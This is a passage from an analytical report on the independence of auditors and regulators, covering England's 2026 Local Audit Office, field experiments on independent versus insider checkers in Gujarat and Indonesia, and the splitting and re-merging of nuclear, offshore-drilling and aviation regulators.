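Its functions went to several organisations. According to *Implementing the new local audit system* (2025), a plan by England's local government ministry (MHCLG), the National Audit Office took over the code, and the company Public Sector Audit Appointments (PSAA) appointed auditors for councils that opted in to its scheme. The FRC inspected the largest audits, and a professional body, the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), licensed the auditors and inspected the rest. Another company appointed auditors for parish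 councils and other small bodies.

This design guarded well against self-review, since no organisation judged its own work, but the results were very poor. Eichler (2026) reported in *New Local Audit Office launched to oversee council accounts* that only 1% of local bodies published audited accounts for 2022/23 on time. The government then set final deadlines, and many auditors who ran out of time issued disclaimers, meaning they gave no opinion on whether the accounts were right. The National Audit Office (NAO) counted 280 submissions from English local authorities for 2024-25 that were either unaudited or disclaimed. Partly for that reason, it could give no opinion on the accounts of the whole UK public sector for the third year in a row.

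The separation is probably only part of the reason audits were late. The government's guidance, *Local audit reform*, lists a shortage of capacity and complicated reporting rules as causes, along with split oversight. Murphy, of Nottingham Trent University, also notes in a review of the system that three successive governments consulted on changes between 2019 and July 2024 but took no substantial action beyond trying to reduce the delays. Still, different bodies were responsible for the code, the contracts, inspection and licensing, so it is easy to see how nobody fixed the late audits.

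In April 2026 Parliament passed the *English Devolution and Community Empowerment Act 2026*, which reunites most of the separated audit functions in a Local Audit Office. The Office legally came into being in July and launched on 1 December 2026. Eichler reports that it will take on its full duties in stages until April 2027. The table compares who does what under the three systems.

| Task | Until 2015 | After 2015 | Under the 2026 Act |
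|---|---|---|---|
| Write the audit code | Audit Commission | NAO | Local Audit Office |
| Appoint councils' auditors and set fees | Audit Commission | PSAA, for councils that opted in | Local Audit Office |
| Oversee audit quality | Audit Commission | FRC and ICAEW | Local Audit Office, which may use an outside registration body |
| Carry out the audits | Commission staff and private firms | Private firms | Private firms, and the Office if it chooses |

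The last row matters most for self-review. For each council, the Office must either appoint a registered auditor or do the audit itself. It may also set up an audit firm, invest in one or support one financially. The government included these powers because too few auditors are willing to do the work, but the powers could make the Office a competitor of the firms it appoints and regulates.

In its 2025 plan, the ministry promised a "clear separation" between the Office's regulatory and operational roles. The main safeguard in the law is section 6F. If the Office carries out audits, it must arrange for people independent of it to monitor, inspect and report on those audits.

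Section 6F has weaknesses, though. The Office arranges its own inspections, so it will presumably choose its own inspectors. Their reports go to the Secretary of State, but the section does not require anyone to publish them. As worded, the section also covers only audits by the Office, not those of a firm the Office owns. Such a firm would face the same registration rules as any other, and the ministry expects ICAEW to keep the register, so some outside check would remain.

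Ministers have considerable influence over the Office. The Secretary of State appoints its chair, can give it grants and can issue directions that it must follow. Under the Act, the minister must consult the Office before issuing a direction, must publish each one, and cannot issue one about a particular council. A minister can ask the Office to review a council whose accounts are persistently late or inadequate, and must then publish a summary of the findings. A supreme audit institution under the same rules would fail the Mexico test of freedom from direction by the executive. The Office is not a supreme audit institution, but its independence still matters because its auditors may well have to criticise councils run by the minister's own party.

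The Office's first chair, Bill Butler, also chairs PSAA, which is due to hand its staff and contracts to the Office in spring 2027. The minister's *Offer of appointment* (McGovern, 2026) requires Butler, as a condition, to step back from all PSAA matters concerning the transfer, including any performance issues. PSAA's *August 2026 update* (2026) states that agreed arrangements protect the independence of both organisations. The overlap should be short, and a chair who already knows the contracts should make the handover easier. But the overlap also makes the Office rely from its first day on recusal, one of the weaker kinds of separation.

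Some decisions on the handover are still open. MHCLG's *Overhauling the local audit system* (2026), published the day before the launch, opened a consultation on questions including what should happen to any surplus that PSAA holds. Florence Eshalomi, who chairs the House of Commons committee on local government, had earlier asked the ministry how the Office would learn from the experience of the Audit Commission, as Carey reported in Local Government Lawyer. Section 6F of the Act addresses the objection about the Commission's own auditors. Otherwise, the government has largely decided that a working system with some conflicts of interest is better than a separated one that produces no audits.

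### Independence on paper and in practice

Unlike the English rules, much of what makes a national auditor independent is unwritten, according to *Strengthening the Independence of Supreme Audit Institutions* (2026), a joint study by the OECD and the INTOSAI Development Initiative, which supports audit institutions around the world. Its researchers visited six countries, interviewed officials and auditors, and collected questionnaires from 50 supreme audit institutions to look for informal factors, such as political habits, professional norms and trust, that determine whether people respect the law.

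Informal factors made up 58% of what the audit institutions said strengthened their independence and 43% of what they said interfered with it. So a good law is not enough to protect independence, though bad or missing law still accounts for more than half of the interference they described.

An older series of surveys used in the study shows how far practice can fall short of the eight principles. The share of supreme audit institutions reporting full access to the information they needed fell from 70% in 2017 to less than half in 2023. Only 20% submitted their budgets directly to the legislature, while 74% had to go through the finance ministry, which is one of the bodies they audit. On average, they published 77% of their audit reports in 2020 and 69% in 2023. The overall independence index fell by only one point out of 100 over the same period, so the decline is uneven, and an average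 can hide a sharp loss of access.

The study also found that ministries' failures can lead auditors to review their own work, a risk the declarations hardly consider. Auditors told the researchers that ministries often fail to keep proper accounts or run their own internal checks, and then expect the supreme audit institution to make up for it. An auditor may then end up repairing the accounting system that the next audit will cover. The same problem arises when a ministry does not act on a recommendation, because people start to expect the auditor to carry it out.

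OECD/IDI therefore recommend strengthening the ministries. In Estonia, for example, all public bodies use the same list of account codes and report regularly to a central system, which leaves the national auditor free to concentrate on external audit. This approach is sensible but slow, and the places that most need stronger ministries are the least able to build them. Indonesia's auditors could hardly have waited for BRR to develop mature accounts before examining its four-year programme.

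These findings rest largely on what people told the researchers, especially auditors, who were in effect assessing their own independence. Auditors might exaggerate interference to win support for bigger budgets, or play it down to avoid offending the government that funds them. Actual disputes provide a partial check on their accounts. Between 2018 and 2025 the INTOSAI Development Initiative opened 18 cases in response to threats to particular institutions, nine of them in INTOSAI's European region. An audit institution thoroughly under its government's control is unlikely to ask for outside help, so these figures don't show that European auditors are the least independent.

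## Do independent checkers report more honestly than insiders?

Auditors may overstate their own independence in a questionnaire. A better test is to have someone with no stake in the result repeat a measurement that another person has already reported, whether of a factory's smoke, a road or a school programme. Some of the difference between the two figures will be honest error, but error can't explain all of it if the difference nearly always favours the same side. Researchers have made comparisons like this in several fields, and in two cases they ran randomised experiments.

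### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential have had to submit an environmental audit every year since 1996. The state's High Court set up the scheme because government inspections seemed to be failing. Each plant hires and pays a private audit firm, whose team visits three times a year, samples the wastewater and boiler smoke, and reports to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. An audit firm may work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator can strike off a firm that files inaccurate reports.

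These auditors are private third parties, the kind of checker furthest from an insider, but the plants they audit pay them. Before the experiment began, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the audits were unreliable. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while proper sampling and laboratory tests at a typical textile factory would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking the samples.

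Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement together with the regulator. They took 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat and moved about half of them, chosen by lottery, to a new system for two years. It changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report contained.
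- Staff from engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the colleges' received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter received 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also made unannounced visits to a sample of plants under the old system, whose auditors did not expect it.

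At those plants, auditors had reported 93% of the readings for particles in boiler smoke as within the legal limit, but the colleges found 59% over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges'. An auditor who invented a reading and wanted to avoid attention would probably choose a number in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

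These figures also let us estimate the share of bad news that a checker reports, which determined the result in the housing agency example. Under the old system, the colleges found about 44% of readings over the limit and the auditors reported about 16%, so the auditors disclosed roughly a third of the violations. Under the new system, the colleges found about 38% and the auditors reported about 33%, so the auditors disclosed roughly 86%. These are net totals, which can hide errors in both directions. The auditors paid by the plants would have fallen well short of the 59% that the housing agency's inspectors had to report to beat outsiders.

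Some audit firms worked under the old and new systems at the same time, and they reported more violations at the plants that were not paying them, so the new system did more than attract more honest firms.

Plants under the new system also polluted less, with average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the comparison group about six months after the last audits. Part of that difference comes from a few extremely dirty comparison plants, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

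Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished violations. When it found a plant at more than ten times the limit, more than 70% of its actions were closure warnings or orders to cut off utilities. For plants less than 50% over the limit, the share was below 10%. So a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report.

Because the four changes were introduced together, the experiment cannot separate their effects. Reported pollution at the plants under the new system jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered, but there was no comparable group without it. The changes probably also depended on each other, since an auditor assigned at random could still take a bribe if nobody repeated the readings. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that over a longer period the colleges might have begun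 to collude with the auditors.

### Making the check certain

People who build something and then account for its cost are insiders in a stricter sense than Gujarat's auditors. Indonesian villages were a good place to study them. Under a national programme funded by a World Bank loan, an elected team in each village bought the stone, hired the workers and built the road. The team then explained its spending to an open village meeting, which had to approve the accounts before the next instalment was paid. The team was in much the same position as BRR, though its budget was only about $8,800.

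In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied 608 such villages in East and Central Java. To estimate what each road had cost, engineers dug ten holes in it to measure the sand, rock and gravel, surveyed local prices and asked villagers about wages. Olken also built four short test roads to measure how much material is normally lost during honest construction. On average, the engineers' estimates were about 24% lower than the spending that villages reported. The teams had claimed for materials and labour that had not gone into the roads, rather than inflating prices.

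The BPKP, the government auditor that later examined some of BRR's contracts, normally audited about 4% of these projects. Olken arranged for 283 of the villages, in randomly chosen subdistricts, to learn before construction that the BPKP would certainly audit them and read the results aloud at a village meeting. Missing spending on the roads was about 19% in these villages and 28% in the others. Olken puts the reduction at about eight percentage points using several methods, but one of them gives only about five points for the roads alone, a reduction that could be due to chance.

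The engineers measured the roads before the final round of audits, so the result mostly reflects the threat of an audit. The effect was not significantly different in villages that the BPKP also visited during construction.

Almost a fifth of the money was still missing in villages that knew auditors were coming. The auditors found something wrong in 90% of the villages, but it was usually paperwork. Half had not kept the daily ledger properly, and 38% had not followed the tendering rules. Such findings can embarrass a village head but rarely prove theft, and few village officials were prosecuted. The threat of an audit seems to have worked best when voters could punish the head. Olken estimates that only about 6% of the money went missing under the audits where the head faced re-election within two years. Officials also gave more project jobs to their relatives when they expected an audit,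 and the auditors did not check for that.

Olken also compared the auditors' marks with the amount of money missing in each village. Villages that the BPKP marked higher for administration had less money missing, which is some evidence that the auditors were not simply selling good reports. Their marks for the physical condition of the road were not related to missing money, which gives some support to Kuntoro's complaint that auditors understood procedures better than reconstruction.

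In other villages, Olken tried to strengthen checking by villagers. Javanese villagers consider it rude to attend a meeting without an invitation, and the village head normally sent the invitations. A head could therefore fill the room with supporters who would approve the accounts. Olken's team handed out 300 or 500 invitations in each of these villages, and in some it added anonymous comment forms. Attendance rose by about 40%, but missing spending fell only slightly on average, and the change was not statistically significant. The invitations did reduce missing wages, probably because workers had a personal reason to check them. They had no effect on missing materials, from which no individual villager lost much. The comment forms helped only where schools distributed them, bypassing the village government.

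That average may hide a difference between audited and unaudited villages. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) re-analysed the experiment and found that villagers' checking had a large effect where there was no audit and no effect where there was one. They argue that people check less when they can rely on a credible auditor. If so, adding an outside checker can weaken an inside one, and a government that combines the two will gain less than the sum of their separate effects.

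### Two ratings of the same project

At the World Bank, staff rate their own finished projects, and a separate unit, the Independent Evaluation Group (IEG), then rates them again. IEG's head, the Director-General for Evaluation, reports to the Bank's boards of executive directors, who represent member governments, not to its president. IEG's mandate includes telling the boards whether the Bank's system for evaluating itself is adequate.

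This reporting line bypasses the managers whose projects IEG rates, but the directors who receive the ratings also approve the Bank's loans, so a bad rating can reflect on their decision as well. In 2015, an external panel that the Bank commissioned recommended that IEG remain an independent unit inside the Bank, according to the campaign group Bretton Woods Project's *The World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group* (2017).

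When a World Bank project ends, the staff write a completion report that includes ratings. The Bank's Independent Evaluation Group (IEG) reviews every report, and completed 307 reviews in the 2025 fiscal year. A reviewer reads the report, interviews the last project leader and assigns IEG's own ratings, without visiting the site. IEG also evaluates about 20% of the Bank's projects in the field.

Suppose that staff call 80 of 100 projects satisfactory and IEG agrees about only 70. Staff and reviewers use the same criteria but can apply them differently. A project leader who has seen a clinic full of patients may count it as a success, while a reviewer who finds no attendance figures in the report may not. The ten-project gap would then include both exaggeration by staff and good results that nobody documented. IEG also has a small incentive to disagree, because a reviewer who always agreed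 with staff would look unnecessary.

Changes over time would be even harder to interpret. If the gap shrank from ten points to four, staff might have become more candid, or they might have learned which claims reviewers accept. A small gap can also hide a large shared error. If staff leave a washed-out bridge out of their report, a reviewer working from that report may never learn of it. The best way to tell bias from a difference in strictness would be to compare both ratings with what evaluators find in the field. If the field evaluators mostly agree with the staff, the desk reviewers have been too harsh. However, IEG does both the desk reviews and the field evaluations, so a sceptic would want someone else to visit at least some of the sites.

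IEG has compared staff judgments with its own on a narrower question, the risks of loans that support changes in a government's policies. The Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank's risk rating record for policy lending slammed by internal evaluator* (2016) reports that Bank staff identified environmental and social risks just over half as often as IEG's experts did. Self-interest could explain the gap, since flagging a risk can make it harder to get one's own loan approved. But IEG also found that staff flagged risks inconsistently, which suggests unclear guidance as well. Because these are forecasts, physical inspection can't settle the disagreement.

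The Bank could make more use of these ratings. The World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group (IEG) concluded that the Bank's self-evaluation systems mainly serve reporting and accountability, and that hardly anyone outside IEG regularly draws lessons from them. According to Devex's *World Bank failing to follow watchdog advice, says IEG report*, IEG has also reported that managers carry out its recommendations poorly and sometimes ignore them. SIGAR had similar trouble with the Defense Department, although SIGAR was much further removed from the agency it oversaw.

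### Who can bury a bad result

IEG reviews every completion report, so Bank staff cannot hide a failure by leaving it out of the sample. But a company that sells reading programmes to schools can decide whether to release an unfavourable study. A favourable one helps it sell the product, because American law has encouraged schools since 2015 to choose programmes backed by evidence.

Wolf, Morrison and colleagues (2020), in *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies*, compared effect sizes from evaluations in the What Works Clearinghouse, the US education department's archive of research that meets its standards. An effect size measures how much better pupils in a programme score than similar pupils outside it, relative to the normal spread of scores. For the same programme, studies conducted or funded by the developer found effects 1.7 times as large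 on average as independent studies did. If an independent study found a gain of 0.10 standard deviations, a developer's study would probably find about 0.17, enough to move a mediocre product up a school's shortlist.

The Hechinger Report's *The dark side of education research* describes a 2019 draft that covered 73 studies with developer involvement and 96 independent ones, in reading and maths. Only 18 programmes had studies of both kinds, so the comparison within programmes rests on far fewer studies than the total suggests. In the draft, the gap between the two kinds of study for those 18 programmes was about 80%.

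The article's abstract, reprinted in the Best Evidence Encyclopedia's *Methodological Features and Effect Sizes* (2021), reports evidence against one explanation of the gap that involves no bias, which is that companies mainly commission studies of their most effective programmes. It is harder to rule out that developers deliver their programmes better during their own trials, with more training and more attention to the teachers. The larger effects would then be real, but a school that bought the programme without the extra help would not get them.

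Wolf and colleagues found some evidence that developers are more likely than independent researchers to withhold disappointing results. A government or foundation that pays for a study expects a report whatever the result, while a company can call a failed trial a pilot and file it away. In a subtler case described by the Hechinger Report, a study dropped struggling pupils from the group using the programme but kept them in the comparison group. Developers also often write their own tests, which may match what the programme teaches more closely than an ordinary exam. An analysis of 645 education studies, also summarised by the Best Evidence Encyclopedia, found that effects were roughly twice as large on tests the experimenters had made as on independent ones.

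Wolf's group counted a study as a developer's even if the company had hired an outside researcher to carry it out. As in Gujarat, an outsider could do the measuring and still depend on someone with a stake in the result. The studies did not always disclose who had funded them, so readers often could not tell, and Wolf had to ask the researchers.

Wolf and colleagues recommend that evaluators register their plans before a study begins, so that others can tell when a trial goes unpublished or a measure changes. This does not require changing the evaluator or the source of funding. Registration would help less against falsified reports.

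### When one public body punishes another

Reporting a violation does little good if nobody acts on it, as with the slightly dirty plants in Gujarat. Even if a government moves enforcement to a separate agency, one public body may still be punishing another, and the two may go easy on each other.

In *When Governments Regulate Governments*, Konisky and Teodoro (2016) tested this with American environmental law, which covers both publicly and privately owned facilities. For air pollution, they used records on about 3,100 power plants and 1,000 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. For drinking water, they used records on 4,277 utilities from 2010 to 2013, about 89% of them publicly owned. They compared facilities in the same state and adjusted for differences such as size, water source and local poverty.

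Public facilities broke the rules more often than private ones. Public power plants and hospitals were about 20% more likely to be high-priority violators of the air pollution law. Public water utilities had about 14% more health violations and 29% more monitoring violations than similar private ones. A monitoring violation usually means that the utility failed to take samples on time, test them properly or report the results, so it is a failure of self-checking. Konisky and Teodoro think monitoring violations are also a better guide to how well a utility is managed than health violations, which may come from a polluted river.

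Among facilities that had broken the air pollution rules, public ones were about 20% less likely to be fined. They were almost as likely as private ones to receive some kind of sanction, so regulators were lenient mainly about fines. The evidence for water utilities is weaker. Public ones were about 3% less likely to face formal enforcement, a difference that could easily arise by chance (p = 0.18). Konisky and Teodoro still count this as support for their argument, partly because their data cover nearly every recorded violation. That seems too strong a reading, given how small the difference is.

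A lower rate of fines does not prove favouritism, because a sensible and honest regulator might still fine public bodies less than companies. Fining a city's water utility takes money from the residents the regulator is trying to protect, and the regulator cannot realistically threaten to close the utility. Public bodies may also have more success in appealing through courts and legislatures. Whatever the regulator's motive, a public agency that breaks the rules has somewhat less to fear than a company does, even when the regulator is a separate agency.

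### What the evidence supports together

The five comparisons changed different parts of the relationship between checker and checked. The following shows which of the four levers (appointment, pay, access and publication) each comparison changed.

| Source | What differed | Why it differed |
|---|---|---|
| Duflo and colleagues | Appointment and pay, plus repeated readings | Lottery |
| Olken | Publication to the village, plus a certain audit; in other villages, access to meetings | Lottery |
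| World Bank Independent Evaluation Group | Appointment, through the line to the boards; access still depends largely on staff reports | The Bank's standing rules |
| Wolf and colleagues | Pay and control over publication | Who chose to fund a study |
| Konisky and Teodoro | None of the four; public or private ownership of the facility | Existing ownership |

The strongest case is for changing who appoints and pays the checker, because a randomised experiment found a large effect and the education studies also support the change. Neither the experiment nor those studies show that outsiders are honest, since the worst reporting in Gujarat came from outside firms and some of the inflated education results probably came from outside researchers.

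In Olken's study, village teams continued to keep the accounts, but less money disappeared because they knew that someone else would check them. In Gujarat, too, auditors knew that the colleges might repeat any reading. Both results fit the theory of collusion, and they support letting an agency keep its own inspectors if outsiders repeat a random part of their work. However, Olken audited every project, and nobody has shown that auditing a tenth of them would work as well.

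There is little evidence on how access affects what checkers report. In all five cases, the checkers could get at least some of what they needed. The World Bank's reviewers have the most limited access, since they mostly judge a project from a report its staff wrote, but nobody has randomly assigned some of them to make site visits and compared their ratings with the others'.

None of the five studies compares agencies that combine implementation and oversight with similar agencies that separate them. Factories, village committees and publishers are also smaller and easier to replace than a reconstruction agency, and a regulator can randomly reassign 200 auditors but can't do the same with ministries. Henderson and Lee's comparison of builders in Aceh examined the houses rather than the reports about them. The experiments therefore give good reasons to change how a government appoints, pays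 and re-checks inspectors, but much weaker reasons to think it needs a second agency to do so.

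## Does splitting an agency in two work, and do the splits last?

The evidence on splitting a whole agency is historical and thin. Governments have usually split an agency after a disaster or years of complaints, and have changed its rules, leaders and budget at about the same time. That makes it hard to tell how much of what followed was due to the split.

The US Atomic Energy Commission, the US Minerals Management Service and Japan's nuclear safety agency each regulated an industry that it, or the ministry above it, was trying to expand. Governments split all three, and since 2025 they have moved some of the separated work back. The US Federal Aviation Administration both runs air traffic control and oversees its safety, and nobody has split it.

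### American reactors

From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted private nuclear power and licensed the plants, so an official who delayed an unsafe design also delayed the industry the Commission was supposed to create. Critics argued for years that the Commission's safety programmes could not prevent a serious accident or limit the harm from one (Carrigan 2012, *Structured to Fail?*, a Harvard dissertation). The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the Commission. It gave regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and research and promotion to an agency that became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

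Some of the NRC's staff kept their old habits after the split, since many of them came from the old Commission. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission under John Kemeny found signs that the old promotional philosophy still influenced how the NRC regulated. But for half a century, a company that wanted to build a private reactor had to satisfy an agency whose job did not include promoting reactors.

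Some private reactors no longer need an NRC licence. The Department of Energy has long approved reactors at its own national laboratories. In June 2025, under an executive order from President Trump, it began a programme to let private developers build and run test reactors elsewhere without one, as Patel reported in *DOE Pilot Program Targets Three Nuclear Test Reactors for 2026 Criticality*. The department's *Reactor Pilot Program* aimed for at least three designs to reach criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by 4 July 2026. The developers receive no government money, but the department assigns teams to help them through the process, according to Inside Climate News' *Department of Energy Announces the Selection of 11 Projects*.

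The department promotes these reactors, sets a public deadline for them, helps the companies meet it and judges whether the designs are safe. An engineer who found a serious fault in May 2026 would have put the July target at risk, much like a housing engineer who fails a trench in the last week of the month.

This is well short of a return to the Atomic Energy Commission. The NRC continues to license commercial power stations, and the department's laboratories know experimental designs very well. But the department offered applicants "a fast track to an NRC license", according to Nuclear News' *DOE opens pilot program to authorize test reactors outside national labs* (2025). NRC staff may therefore have to review a design that another part of the government has approved and that is already running. E&E News' *DOE puts 11 small reactor projects on a faster track* also notes that developers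 can now choose between the two approval processes, which could lead the processes to compete. Gujarat's factories could also choose their auditors, although they paid them as well.

The NRC's members now have less job security as well. President Trump dismissed one of them, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025, and the Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* a year later makes such dismissals very hard to challenge.

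### Japan's age limit for reactors

Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. After the meltdowns at Fukushima in March 2011, critics blamed this arrangement for the agency's closeness to the power companies. In September 2012 the government replaced it with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, attached to the Environment Ministry. The prime minister appoints the authority's commissioners with parliament's consent.

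Under rules that took effect in July 2013, a reactor could run for 40 years, with one extension of up to 20 years if it met strict safety requirements. In February 2023 a majority of the NRA's commissioners voted to remove this limit from the reactor safety law (World Nuclear News, *NRA approves use of Japanese reactors beyond 60 years*). According to METI, the limit has come under the Electricity Business Act, which METI administers, since 6 June 2025.

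According to Argus Media, extensions now need approval from METI's minister, and time that a reactor spends offline for safety reviews or court orders no longer counts towards the limit. Arab News Japan cited a reactor in the Fukui region that stood idle for 12 years after Fukushima and can now make up lost time. After a public consultation, METI also wrote the application procedures and the guidelines its own minister uses to decide.

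The Japan Atomic Industrial Forum (JAIF) argues that the limit had always been a policy on how long to use nuclear power, not a safety rule. The argument has some merit, because neutrons make a reactor's steel vessel brittle only while the reactor is running, so its age in calendar years is a rough measure of wear. The NRA also still decides whether reactors are safe, and must check an ageing reactor at least every ten years once it has run for 30.

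But a fixed limit had one advantage over an inspection: no one had to find fault with a particular plant. Unless METI refuses an extension, stopping an old reactor now depends on the NRA finding a safety problem and defending that finding against a power company and, quite possibly, the ministry. The move doesn't undo the 2012 split, but it makes the NRA's job harder.

### Oil in the Gulf of Mexico

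The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the US Interior Department, leased the seabed to oil companies, regulated their drilling and collected the government's share of the revenue. Strict regulation meant less drilling and therefore less revenue. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded, killing 11 workers and releasing about 4.9 million barrels of oil. A month later Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced that the department would divide what he called MMS's "three distinct and conflicting missions" (The Regulatory Review, *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster*, 2011).

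Revenue collection moved to a new office in October 2010. A year later the department gave leasing to the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM) and safety to the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE).

On 10 July 2026 Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed an order merging BOEM and BSEE into a Marine Minerals Administration. In the order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, the department argues that the two bureaus had duplicate leadership and computer systems and spent too much effort coordinating. It says reviews of the spill mainly blamed operational failures by companies, and that the stricter safety rules it has adopted since then remain in force. It also expects the merger to advance the administration's "energy dominance" priorities. The revenue office stays separate to avoid conflicts of interest.

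Nobody disputes the department's point that the companies made the mistakes, but it doesn't settle the disagreement over whether a more vigilant regulator would have caught them.

NRDC, an environmental group, opposed the merger in *Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*. The group credits the split to an independent commission that investigated the spill and found dangerous conflicts of interest in housing leasing and safety together. The commission did criticise the arrangement, but Salazar had announced the split almost eight months before the commission reported. Two days before Burgum signed the order, senior Democrats in Congress asked GAO to investigate whether the merger could weaken oversight, according to *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (Office of Rep. Jared Huffman, 2026).

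Jim Noe, an energy lawyer, was less surprised by the merger. According to his firm, Holland & Knight, he said that people had talked about reuniting the bureaus ever since 2011, and that the merger came from a long-discussed wish for efficiency rather than pressure from the oil industry. The new agency will also have fewer staff to divide among its duties. Northey and Stevenson (2026), in *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge*, reported that both bureaus had lost scores of staff and that the administration wanted to cut their funding.

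It is hard to tell whether 15 years of separation made drilling safer, because during those years the department also tightened its rules on well control and blowout preventers, required companies to run safety management systems and brought in third-party checks.

### Did the combined agency cause the spill?

The main challenge to the case for splitting MMS is Carrigan's *Structured to Fail?* (2017), which grew out of the dissertation. Carrigan accepts that agencies with combined missions do worse on average. From 2002 to 2008 the White House budget office scored nearly every federal programme from 0 to 100 on whether it had met its goals, and the dissertation averages these scores for 144 agencies.

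| Type of agency | Number | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Only regulates | 11 | 63.3 |
| Does not regulate | 95 | 56.2 |
| Regulates and does other work | 38 | 47.9 |

The combined agencies scored about nine points lower than all the others together, and the gap remained when Carrigan controlled for funding and for differences between departments. However, the combined agencies' regulatory programmes scored about the same as their other programmes (49.0 and 48.2). If these agencies were sacrificing regulation to their other work, their regulatory scores would probably be clearly lower.

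The scores have limits. In its review of the book, the Cato Institute notes that the executive branch was rating its own programmes, and Carrigan concedes this. The ratings were also made under a Republican president, and agencies with conservative reputations scored higher. More importantly for safety, a score measured success against a programme's stated goals, so a regulator with easy goals could score well.

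Carrigan's history of MMS is more persuasive, at least about revenue. MMS had already separated its revenue collectors from its regulators. In 2008, 56% of its accounting and budget staff worked in Colorado and fewer than 1% in Louisiana, while 69% of its engineers and investigators worked in Louisiana and 5% in Colorado, so few inspectors on the Gulf coast are likely to have thought much about royalties.

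Most of the criticism of MMS was about revenue collection. Between 1986 and 2009, GAO published 34 reports mainly about revenue collection and seven mainly about the offshore side. If MMS had neglected safety in order to raise money, its revenue side should have done well.

Critics also pointed out that Congress let MMS pay for some of its regulation with money from oil leases. But this money was rent on leases that were not yet producing oil, and Congress fixed the amount in advance. Delaying a well would, if anything, have kept the rent coming in.

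Carrigan puts more of the blame on politics. From 1995 Congress passed a series of laws to encourage offshore drilling or improve revenue collection, including one in 2006 that ordered MMS to offer companies 8.3 million acres of the Gulf. Until the mid-1990s, 21 congressional hearings with MMS witnesses dealt substantially with offshore regulation. In the next 15 years only one discussed regulation at any length, and that one was mainly about drilling on land. Public opinion moved the same way, with more Americans favouring economic growth over environmental protection by early 2010. *Why Agencies Fail*, a post on a Middlebury College site, similarly argues that the agency did what members of Congress from the Gulf region expected when it sped up BP's permit.

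Before 1982, according to Carrigan, the Bureau of Land Management planned and sold offshore leases, while the Geological Survey supervised the drilling and collected the royalties. The two agencies argued over who was responsible for what, applications piled up, and companies took oil without reporting it. A House committee that approved of creating MMS complained of "neglect, duplication, and turf wars".

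Separation inside MMS had caused a similar problem. When an oil company corrected its production figures, the offshore staff did not pass the correction to the revenue staff, who might discover a wrong payment only years later. Carrigan therefore warned in 2012 that dividing leasing from safety could bring the old problems back. Salazar's own plan had described the functions outside the revenue office as "tightly interconnected", though it projected that the revenue office itself would move quickly and largely intact.

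Fourteen years later the department merged the two bureaus that Carrigan expected to have trouble working apart, and left the revenue office separate. This supports the theory, but it is only one case, and an administration eager for more drilling had other reasons to merge the bureaus.

The best evidence in Carrigan's MMS study concerns revenue and regulation, but the 2026 merger reunites leasing and regulation. The dissertation acknowledges that putting leasing and regulation side by side created the conditions for conflict. Some MMS scientists complained that managers gave too little weight to their warnings about environmental risks when leasing parts of the seabed.

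The political argument can also support a split. Congress may have held so few hearings on offshore safety partly because no separate safety regulator existed for it to question. Carrigan accepts that separation could help if it protected officials from pressure, but doubts that any regulator could have resisted such a united push for drilling. If one had, politicians would probably have called it a rogue agency.

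Investigators found that inspectors in the Lake Charles office in Louisiana had accepted meals, hunting trips and sports tickets from offshore companies. An employee explained that almost all the inspectors had worked on the same platforms, and that some had been friends with the workers all their lives. A reorganisation in Washington would not have changed those relationships, so the scandal is not clear evidence for or against splitting the agency.

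### Air traffic control

Of the four cases, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) comes closest to an agency that polices its own work. Its Air Traffic Organization guides planes. In 2004 the FAA set up an Air Traffic Safety Oversight Service to oversee that organisation independently, but both answer to the FAA's Administrator.

Britain once had a similar arrangement, with National Air Traffic Services (NATS) inside the Civil Aviation Authority. In 2001 the government made NATS a separate company, part-owned by airlines and staff, and left the Authority to regulate it. NATS's flight-planning system still broke down in August 2023, disrupting the journeys of more than 700,000 passengers, but the Authority could then commission an independent review of a company it did not run.

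On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. The helicopter was on Route 4, which follows the Potomac past the airport. A helicopter at the route's maximum altitude could pass about 75 feet below a plane landing on runway 33. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which is independent of the FAA, investigated, and its chair, Jennifer Homendy (2026), gave Congress the board's analysis in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*.

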